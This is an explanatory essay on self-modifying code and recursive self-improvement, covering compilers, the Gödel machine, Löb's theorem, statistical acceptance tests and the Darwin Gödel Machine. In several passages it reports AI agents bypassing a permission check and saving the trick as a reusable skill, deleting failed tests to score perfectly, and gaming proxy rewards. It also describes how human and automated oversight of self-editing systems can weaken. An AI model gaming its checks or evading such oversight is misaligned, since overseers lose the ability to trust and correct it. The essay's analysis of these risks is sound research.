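Attackers are much quicker. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote that owners already faced a race to deal with published flaws, and that the time from publication to first attack had shrunk to days. The FBI has seen attackers go from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords and keys an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

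Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a published flaw and an organisation takes 75 days to install the patch. The organisation is exposed for 70 days. If AI cut the attackers' five days to zero, the exposure would rise to 75 days, only 7% more. If attackers still needed five days but the organisation installed the patch in 30, the exposure would fall to 25 days. Faster attackers therefore add little exposure time for a slow organisation, although cheap agents make an attack during that time much more likely. An organisation that patches within five days would go from having no exposure to this flaw to being exposed until it installed the patch.

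Haigh therefore advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes a case from the autumn in which researchers using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. The flaws could in theory have let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Governments and companies around the world had to update their servers urgently, even though defenders had found the flaws.

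Patching in haste carries its own risks. TechRadar's *‘We are too busy currently’* suggests that a run of outages in November, which affected Microsoft's services, banks and US air traffic control, came from organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the disruptions to technical problems, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it. The FBI now advises organisations to check updates before installing them and to be ready to remove a harmful one quickly. Following this advice is slower than installing every update immediately.

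Patching is also only part of security. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual review began in one of four ways. Two of these were phishing (tricking people into giving away access) and the misuse of valid accounts. Patching software doesn't stop an attacker from using a password that an employee has handed over. The remedies for these two problems are better login methods, fewer permissions and fewer systems exposed to the internet. Roth goes further and recommends withdrawing any service whose existence can't be justified.

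Letting a machine install patches without human approval would shorten the wait for them. Lin and colleagues place such a system in the highest of their four tiers of authority because its actions can affect shared code, passwords and running services. They recommend narrow permissions, logs of every action, human approval and a way to undo changes. Each approval adds back some of the delay, but without one, a faulty patch or a malicious patch from someone who had tampered with the system could reach every machine within minutes.

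## What counts as self-modifying code

"Self-modifying code" has two senses. In the older, narrow sense, a program alters its own instructions while running. In the wider sense, a system edits its own source code, scaffold or weights, and the edited version runs afterwards. Worries about systems drifting out of control nearly always concern the wider sense.

### Instructions that change while the program runs

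A computer stores a program's instructions in memory alongside its data, so a program can overwrite an instruction much as it would a number. On early machines this was a routine way to work through a list. The loop in the averaging function might have contained the instruction "add the number at address 100 to the total". After each pass, the program added 1 to the address inside that instruction, so the next pass read address 101 and the one after that read 102. According to a comment that Ward (2014) quotes on the newsgroup comp.compilers, stepping through memory like this and returning from subroutines were the main historical reasons for self-modifying code.

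A common modern example is the just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. The idea dates from 1960, as Myreen (2010) notes in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, and fast implementations of languages such as Java and C# depend on it. Some of these compilers translate each piece of a program only when the program first reaches it. The running code calls the translator, which may then overwrite that code, for example by replacing the call with a direct jump to the new translation.

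Such programs are hard to verify. *Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) points out that the usual methods of proving programs correct assume that the code in memory never changes. A proof about line 5 of the averaging function is no use if the program may have replaced line 5 before running it. Tests have the same weakness because they check only the instructions in memory at the time.

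Shao and colleagues dropped the assumption that code stays fixed and built a proof method that treats it as ordinary data. Myreen later verified a complete just-in-time compiler, though for a toy language with only eight instructions. His proof had to account for the instruction cache, a separate copy of recent instructions inside the processor, because the processor can keep running the old copy after the program overwrites the original.

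Shao and colleagues count a program as self-modifying if it loads, generates or alters code while it runs. That includes the part of an operating system that loads other programs, which few people would worry about.

### Editing source, scaffold or weights

In the wider sense, a change usually takes effect between runs. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent at time t as a pair, A<sub>t</sub> = (θ<sub>t</sub>, Σ<sub>t</sub>). Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold, including its prompts, memory and tools. Slightly simplified, their definition of self-improvement is

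A<sub>t+1</sub> = U(A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>)

where s<sub>t</sub> is something the agent produced by running, such as a record of failed attempts or a proposed edit, and U is the procedure that turns it into a lasting change.

The definition excludes anything the agent keeps only during a task. A coding agent that reads an error message and tries another edit has changed its context, which the scaffold normally discards when the task ends. If the agent saves what it learned in a file that the scaffold loads for every task, it has changed Σ, even if it added only one sentence.

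The formula does not require the new version to be better. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels. Self-modification changes the code without improving it, as when a virus rewrites itself to evade detection software. Self-improvement makes the system perform better by tuning it within a fixed method, and the gains shrink once the easy ones are gone. Recursive self-improvement requires each version to be better than the last at producing its successor, and it could replace the original method several times.

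To count as recursive on this scale, a system would have to design a faster kind of memory rather than buy more, because buying more would not make it better at improving itself. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the third level, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

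Other definitions are looser. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system help modify itself, keep the changes and use the revised system from then on. An agent that permanently adds a useful tool to its scaffold would qualify. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) bases its definition on whether a kept change alters how the next improvement is made, which is closer to Yampolskiy's third level. So people can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

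### Five questions

It is often more useful to ask five questions about a system than to argue over which definition it meets:

1. What does it change: instructions in memory, source code, scaffold or weights?
2. Is the editor, the part that produces the changes, among the things that change?
3. Is the evaluator among them?
4. Does the change persist into later versions?
5. Who approves it?

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use three similar dimensions: how long a change lasts, how much of the system can change, and how far the process runs without outside help. They note that the three need not increase together. To show why persistence matters, they describe two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One keeps no record of it, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and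 uses it again in later ones.

The table applies the questions to ordinary repair and six harder cases.

| Case | What changes | Editor changes? | Evaluator changes? | Persists? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet repairing PHP | PHP's source | No | Normally no | Yes, in PHP | PHP's developers |
| Just-in-time compiler | Instructions in memory | Normally no | No | No | Nobody, for each change |
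| Compiler compiling its own source | Its machine code | Yes | No | Yes | Its developers |
| Prophet repairing Prophet | Its source | In part | In part | Yes, if installed | Whoever installs the patch |
| Agent that helps write its next version | Scaffold and training code, and so later weights | Yes | In part | Yes | Developers, with AI reviewers |
| Agent editing its scaffold unattended | Scaffold | In part | Only if within its reach | Yes | An automatic score |
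| Model trained on its own outputs | Weights | In part | Only if the model grades itself | Yes | Training program, then developers |

### Prophet on Prophet

Ordinary patch generation is not self-modification, because the repair system and the program it repairs are separate. When a repair system R repairs a program P, it produces a new program, P′ = R(P), and R does not change. Prophet, for example, stays the same however many bugs it repairs in PHP.

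Automatic repair becomes self-modification when the repair tool R patches itself instead of another program P. The result is R′ = R(R), and once somebody installs R′, the next patch comes from a program that the last patch altered. The repair technique is the same in both cases.

Suppose that Prophet, which repairs C programs, were itself written in C and had its own test suite. Suppose too that it crashed on any program with no passing tests, because it divides by the number of passing tests. Given a test that exposes the crash, Prophet would rank its own statements as candidates for repair, try conditions just before the division and quite possibly find the missing check for zero, since its model scores such checks highly. With the patch installed, Prophet could repair programs that used to crash it.

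If Prophet repaired its own source code, it would be no better at telling good patches from bad ones, because its learned weights would stay the same and it would score every candidate patch as before. Changing the weights would require retraining, perhaps with Prophet's own repair added to the training examples.

Prophet repairing a bug in its own code would be self-improvement on Yampolskiy's scale. The repair could also be a step towards recursive self-improvement if the bug had made Prophet compute one of its ranking features wrongly, because fixing it would improve the ranking of all later patches, including patches to Prophet itself. Prophet would soon run out of such bugs to fix, because most bugs need patches outside its search space.

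The larger problem is wrong patches. Of Prophet's 39 first answers, 15 were correct. At that rate, three self-repairs in a row would all be correct only about 6% of the time if nobody reviewed them. Prophet's source also includes the code that runs the tests and determines whether a patch passes. The old copy tests a new patch, but once that patch is installed, the new copy tests the next one. A wrong patch to the testing code could therefore weaken every later check, much as the patched PHP interpreter could affect its own test results.

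### Compilers

A compiler that compiles its own source changes the program that makes the changes, but the process is quite limited. Suppose its developers add a new optimisation to the source. The old compiler translates that source into compiler 1, which can apply the optimisation to other programs but doesn't benefit from it, because the old compiler, which lacks the optimisation, produced compiler 1's machine code. Compiler 1 translates the same source into compiler 2, which does benefit and runs faster. If compiler 2 translates the source again, the result should be identical to compiler 2, because compilers 1 and 2 both follow the same source. Any further improvement has to come from the developers.

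Yampolskiy gives rough figures for a related case, in which a program that speeds up other programs is run on itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. If each later gain shrank by the same proportion, the total speedup would level off at about 24%. The gains shrink because a faster optimiser mostly finds the same optimisations sooner.

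Defining self-modifying code by whether its changes persist requires some care, because a compiler can also pass a hidden back door to its successors, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984.

The just-in-time compiler is the only case in the table that is self-modifying in the narrow sense, and it is probably the least worrying. Its changes disappear when the program closes, and the translator itself normally doesn't change. Nobody approves each translation, but the compiler's developers can test the translator before anyone uses it.

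### Agents that work on their own successors

*When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Engineers direct and review the work. Not all of this code affects the next model, but an ordinary patch to the training code or the scaffold can, so Claude can end up changing itself through the company's own development process.

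Whether this counts as *self*-modification depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the "self" in recursive self-improvement to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that the cycle can run through people, agents and automated evaluators, with no single AI rewriting itself. It adds that greater AI participation doesn't by itself show that each cycle increases the capacity for the next.

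Yampolskiy called such mixed teams "indirect" recursive self-improvement, but doubted in 2015 that the term fitted, because the human scientists in the loop stayed the same. That objection is weaker now that the AI writes most of the code, although Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing goals.

Claude is also part of the evaluator in this case. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This improves safety, but a reviewer built on the same family of models as the author may well miss the same things, and a flaw that reached a later model could affect both the author and the reviewer.

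People remain the final check only if they have time to review the work. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy quoted in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check agents' work in time. A company in that position would still answer the fifth question with "our engineers", even though their approval would mean much less.

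An agent that edits its scaffold unattended has no such reviewers, and which edits stay usually depends on a benchmark score. The model's weights are fixed, so only part of the agent changes. A better scaffold could still lead to better scaffold edits, because editing a scaffold is a coding task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* classifies a system as a precursor to recursive self-improvement if its outer rules for proposing and judging changes stay largely fixed.

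Those fixed rules also provide some protection. An agent that can edit its own tests can get a perfect score by deleting the ones it fails. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system must keep some parts unchanged, such as its goals and the code that verifies changes. (The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite even its own proof checker, provided it first proves that the change is worthwhile.)

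*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls a system "open-ended" only if it alters the criteria or machinery of improvement as well as itself. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys instead study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, with people auditing the results. The survey can't cover AI companies' unpublished work, which may be the most advanced.

### Models trained on their own outputs

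Ren and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an indirect form of self-improvement, because the model's own behaviour supplies the training data. One could fairly object that the training program, which does all the editing, never changes. The evaluator usually stays fixed too, unless the model grades its own outputs, as in the "self-rewarding" methods that Gong and colleagues describe.

Training a model on its own outputs can also make it worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe model collapse, in which each generation learns from data polluted by earlier generations and the outputs become less varied. This permanently changes the weights without improving the model, so it belongs on the lowest of Yampolskiy's levels.

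In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities let a model edit its weights directly, without a training program. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers gave the model its 27 billion weights, a Python workspace and graded answers to practice maths problems. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate across sessions.

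In an experiment described in the same article, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised that model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The gain was far larger, but GPT-6 Astra was editing a different model, not itself, so this was ordinary patch generation applied to weights instead of source code.

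## Proving that a change to oneself is safe

In the cases above, whether a self-change stays usually depends on a score or a person's decision. A much stricter rule is to make a change only after proving that it is beneficial.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for something like this rule in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post introducing a paper he wrote with Herreshoff. He worried that small risks add up. If each self-change has an independent 1% chance of going catastrophically wrong, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63% after 100 changes and over 99.99% after 1,000. Testing each change still leaves some chance of catastrophe. A proof depends on its axioms, the assumptions it starts from, but if those are true, the hundredth proved change is no riskier than the first. He limited the argument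 to changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as edits to the code that represents a system's goals.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a system that follows the rule strictly. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring statements inspired it. The machine's program has two parts. One does the ordinary work, such as steering a robot, and the other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the whole program, including itself. Both parts can start out slow and crude.

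The proof searcher begins with axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory;
- what each instruction and action costs, and which inputs count as rewards;
- whatever its designers know about the environment, including probabilities;
- the program's own initial code;
- the goal, in the form of a utility function;
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

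One hardware axiom might state that the address of the next instruction goes up by one at every step unless a certain bit is set. Including the program's own code in the axioms isn't circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

The utility function gives a number to each situation the machine could be in. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

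u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the content of the memory, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the machine's last step. E is the expected value, given what the axioms allow the environment to do.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that propose a replacement for the machine's code and build a proof line by line. They can only add an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines, or an observation of the machine's own memory, so no invalid step can get in. After adding lines, a program can call a routine that checks whether the last one has this form:

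u(switch to the replacement at time t<sub>1</sub>) > u(do not switch at time t<sub>1</sub>)

The time t<sub>1</sub> lies slightly in the future because the check takes time. If the line has the right form and t<sub>1</sub> has not passed, the machine waits until t<sub>1</sub> and hands control to the replacement. The replacement can overwrite nearly everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It can also change the utility function, provided the change is better under the old one.

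The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. Suppose a rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install and doubles the speed of a routine that would otherwise take up half of the machine's remaining trillion steps. The rewrite saves about 250 billion steps. If the axioms imply that extra time brings extra reward, it follows that making the rewrite has the higher utility.

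### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that every change the Gödel machine makes to itself is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This follows from the theorem the machine must prove before each change, because the value of not switching already includes whatever the current program might find later.

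Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but end the search, and the current program would soon find a rewrite worth 150. Not switching is then worth about 150, so the theorem that switching now is better is false. A machine with sound axioms will not prove it, whereas a system that accepted any improvement would make the first rewrite and get only 110.

The theorem compares the new program only with what the old one would have done, so it doesn't show that the new program is the best possible. It also holds for a machine that never finds a proof and so never changes. Because the comparison is of expected reward, a proved change can still turn out badly through bad luck.

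The proof of optimality assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. For the result to hold in a real machine, the axioms must also be true. If they leave out the fact that memory chips occasionally flip a bit, the machine can have a valid proof and still damage itself. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests a version whose proofs are about probabilities.

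The goal matters just as much. Schmidhuber notes that in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, because its utility function counts this as an improvement.

### Rice's theorem

Proving that a change is good means establishing facts about what a program will do. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

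No checker can tell, for every program, whether it averages lists correctly. Suppose one could. Take any program E and write a new program that runs E first and, if E finishes, averages the list correctly. The new program is correct exactly when E finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether E finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

The theorem still allows people to verify particular programs. Someone can prove that the repaired averaging function is correct for every list, and Myreen proved a whole just-in-time compiler correct. But no method works on every program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends this limit to methods that may give no answer on difficult cases, as long as they never certify an unsafe agent. Every such method misses at least one safe agent, although any single safe agent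 could in principle be proved safe.

This is less of a problem for self-modification than the paper's title suggests. A system can reject every change it cannot prove safe, and it loses only some good changes by doing so. It also writes its own candidates, so it can favour code that is easy to reason about. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

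*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) draws the same boundary. Its guarantees cannot hold for all systems without limits on computation, but designers can recover them by limiting the time for each evaluation and the number of proposals. A finite check can still be impractical, as Dijkstra's multiplier showed. Yampolskiy points out that a proof covers only the exact code it was written for, so every rewrite needs a new one, though he suspects that re-proving slightly changed code is easier than starting again.

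### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

Another difficulty arises when the new version will itself rely on proofs. A proof system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, can be said to trust itself about a statement φ if it proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only if it also proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself except when it "already knows the answer".

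The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ", and suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. If T proves L, then T can also verify that proof, so it proves "T proves L". Combined with L, this gives φ. So if T proves L, T proves φ, and T can prove this fact about itself.
2. Since T trusts itself about φ, it can go one step further and prove "if T proves L, then φ".
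3. But that is L. So T has proved L, and by step 1 it proves φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". If a system of this kind could prove that everything it proves is true, it would also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can prove that its successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it must also prove that whatever T proves safe is safe, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent therefore cannot approve its successor in this way, even if the successor is an exact copy.

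The agent can't avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's actions in advance, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises work by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The agent has to reason about the successor in general terms instead.

One workaround is to give the first agent a stronger system, made up of T and an extra axiom that T is sound. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only an agent with a system weaker than T, and so on. An agent that started with 100 such axioms would run out after 100 generations.

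Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve successors with the same goals and way of deciding. They called these tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by strict logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any agent in the real world must.

The Gödel machine faces a similar difficulty. Schmidhuber says that a proof of the target theorem covers all later changes the new program will make. If the new program will also change itself whenever it finds a proof, the machine needs some reason to expect those later proofs to be right. By Löb's theorem, it cannot prove in general that its own proofs are sound.

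An agent can prove some useful things about its successor despite Löb's theorem. For example, if the successor's code includes a small, fixed filter that stops it from writing files outside one folder, the agent can prove that the filter works by analysing it, without trusting any of the successor's reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests similarly restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.

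Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referring sentences, and offers two that remain consistent. Limiting the length of proofs is not enough, because a version of Löb's theorem still applies.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Building on this, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, the agent would not prefer to do so. The paper shows that an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself if it picks its whole plan at once, covering every situation it might meet, and its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. Any plan with self-modification then has an equally good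 counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes every decision in one computation never has to trust a later decision. An agent that decides one situation at a time does have to trust its later decisions, but it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, with no memory of the first press, and earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red now, and it would do better to modify itself. To prove their second theorem, the researchers assume that such traps do not occur. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then look for weaker ones.

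Even a complete solution would show only that an agent keeps its properties when it modifies itself, and those properties could include harmful goals.

It isn't clear how much this matters for today's systems. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to chess, where someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power has little hope of building a program that plays well with a limited amount. A commenter on his post replied that there were so many possible designs for AI that work on any one was unlikely to be relevant. So far the commenter seems right about the paper's design, since coding agents don't choose their actions by formal proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

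### Writing down "better"

The more practical obstacle is that a proof needs a precise statement, and nobody knows how to formally define "better" for a general-purpose system. Yampolskiy argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area comes with a loss in another. If one version of a program is better at chess and the other at poker, someone has to decide how much each game counts.

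Some improvements avoid the problem, such as Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a routine. If a new routine always gives the same outputs as the old one and runs faster, it is better for almost any purpose, and both conditions are easy to state formally. But to prove that a change makes a coding agent write better patches, someone would need axioms about what programmers will ask for and what they will mean by it.

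Designers could use a reward instead, such as one point for each patch that passes its tests. But a Gödel machine with this utility function would adopt a rewrite that produced more wrong patches, as long as they passed, because it would have a proof that the rewrite increased its utility. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a system whose true score falls as it optimises a proxy for that score, even though its goals never change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also needs an extra condition to extend its guarantees about reward to what people ideally want.

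### Proofs that a machine can check

Finding proofs used to look like an obstacle in itself. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher gives each program a share of the search time that shrinks as the program gets longer. In a language with 32 instructions, a particular ten-instruction program gets about one part in 10<sup>15</sup> of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10<sup>18</sup> steps, or about 36 years at a billion steps a second.

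Language models can now write long proofs without a search of this kind. They often write them for Lean, a proof checker that verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the model. The models make proofs much easier to find, but Löb's theorem still applies, and it is still difficult to say what "better" means.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that proves mathematical statements in Lean and whose own code changes. A fixed program outside the agent's control rechecks each proof, regardless of what the agent reports about its success. The program rejects proofs with placeholders for missing steps, blocks commands that could swap the required theorem for an easier one, and reverts or rejects any tampering with the checker's files.

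These precautions give the agent a trustworthy evaluator, unlike the weak tests in earlier sections. But Lean certifies only the agent's mathematics. The claim that a new version of the agent's code is better than the last one still rests on a score that counts verified results.

The same distinction between a proof and what it proves applies to code verification. A verified patch comes with a proof that the patched program meets a specification, a formal description of what it should do. For the averaging function, the proof would cover every possible list, so a patch that overfits the tests could not be verified. But the proof is only as good as the specification. The table shows which of three patches meet each of three specifications.

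| Specification | Always return 0 | Return 0 for an empty list | Raise an error for an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function always returns a number | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 for an empty list, otherwise the average | No | Yes | No |
| An error for an empty list, otherwise the average | No | No | Yes |

Every "yes" could be backed by a correct proof. The first specification accepts a patch that removes the function's purpose, much as Kali's patches did, and we cannot use a proof to decide which of the other two specifications is right.

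Small details can also make a specification wrong. A specification for an averaging function might naturally require that the result times the length of the list equal the total. But Python rounds when it divides, so for 49 numbers that add up to 1, the result times 49 comes to 0.9999999999999999. The specification has to allow for rounding, or a correct program will fail it.

A correct specification can also become wrong later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimise programs that check user permissions. One optimisation stored the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed version. This took less computation and passed the full set of tests. The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere, which someone could revoke without changing the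 token's version.

After the rules changed, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised allowed forbidden actions. The original programs, which checked permission every time, were still correct. The optimised programs had passed tests but had no formal proofs. A proof that they met the old rules would not have helped, because those rules no longer applied. When Zhang and colleagues required the running program to pass tests for the new rules, none of the 72 programs in the experiment failed on safety in the main tests, and two did in a separate set.

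### Statistical guarantees

Most working systems that edit themselves, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep changes that do well on a benchmark. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test that still falls short of proof. The system accepts a change only with strong statistical evidence that it improves a chosen score, and it limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. One part proposes changes freely, and a separate confirmation step decides which to accept.

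A system can partly address Yudkowsky's worry about risks that add up by dividing a single 5% allowance for accepting useless changes among all the changes it tries, for instance 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The chance of ever accepting a useless change then stays below 5%, however long the process runs. Without this division, a system that tries 100 useless changes, each with an independent 5% chance of looking good by luck, has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one.

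The drawback is that each change needs more evidence than the last. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard but rather cautious formula, confirming a gain of five percentage points takes about 3,000 test tasks for the first change and about 8,000 for the tenth. Confirming a one-point gain takes 25 times as many. Wu and colleagues present their method as a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and using resources on checks. Their experiments so far are numerical and synthetic.

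Self-modification can also violate the assumptions behind statistical tests. A system that keeps proposing changes can learn to exploit weaknesses in the test, and a change can alter the kind of tasks the system later encounters. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this by letting a fixed language model adjust only three settings of its scaffold, including its step limit. The method uses a test that stays valid however often the results are checked, corrects for the shift in tasks that a change causes, and rejects the change when the evidence is unclear. Each statistical tool has a proof, but the paper states that the combination has not been proved safe when the system writes its own proposals.

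Changes to the learning system itself can undermine the guarantees too. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a result by Wang and others that general guarantees about learning still hold after self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible the system can become. A flexible enough model can memorise any finite set of examples, so its success on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones.

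Statistical certificates are also weakest on rare catastrophes, which worried Yudkowsky most. A change could raise the average score by five points but also make the system delete a customer's database once in 10,000 tasks. A run of 8,000 test tasks would miss that fault 45% of the time. Even if all 8,000 went well, the rate of such disasters could still be as high as one in 2,700 at the usual 95% confidence level.

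## Systems that rewrite their own code and test the result

It is not feasible to prove that a change will make a coding agent write better patches. The alternative is to make the change and test the new version on a set of tasks. Testing can lead to accepting a bad change, but it requires only a benchmark, not axioms about what programmers want.

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could already rewrite and test its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Newer systems use an automatic score in place of the user's judgment.

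### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known of these systems. The system starts with a single coding agent that runs on a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool that runs commands and another that displays or overwrites whole files, so changing one line with the second tool requires rewriting the entire file. The agent can edit its own tools, prompts and control code, which are ordinary Python.

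Each round begins with a choice of parent from an archive of all the working versions so far. The choice is random, but each version has a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the version solves, and n is the number of working versions made directly from it, its "children". The first factor rises with the score. It is 0.5 for a version that solves half the tasks and about 0.047 for one that solves a fifth, so the better version is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent if both have the same number of children. The second factor falls as a version gains children. After nine children, the better version's weight drops to 0.05, about the same as that of the weaker version with none. The weight never reaches zero, so a poor version can still become a parent.

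Next, a second model, OpenAI's o1, gets the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the failed patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It has to propose one improvement that would help across projects and write it up like a bug report. The parent then receives the report as a normal coding task, with its own code as the project to change, and the edited code becomes the child.

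Testing a version on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified costs about $350, so the tests come in stages. Each new version first tries ten tasks, which mainly shows whether it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more. A version that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive then tries another 140, for a total of 200.

The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench, about half of the children met this condition. The program discards the rest because they cannot make further changes. Keeping lower-scoring children was useful, because two ancestors of the best final agent scored lower than their own parents.

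### What eighty rounds achieved

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its best agent performed about as well as the leading open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

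A human developer might have made most of the changes. The agent gained tools for viewing selected lines and for replacing a piece of text without rewriting the file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Sakana AI, whose researchers worked on the project, adds in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the agent learned to record what it had tried and why that had failed.

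Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of it removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from the 50 tasks used during the search, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

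In the third row, the agents that solve the tasks improve, but the agent that edits them never does. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not require an improving editor. The other 11 points are suggestive evidence, at most, that better coding agents also make better edits to themselves, because the SWE-bench scores come from single runs and the full system's run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed editor. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

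The archive made a bigger difference. Without it, a bad edit stays in every later version, and the SWE-bench score rose by only three points in 80 rounds.

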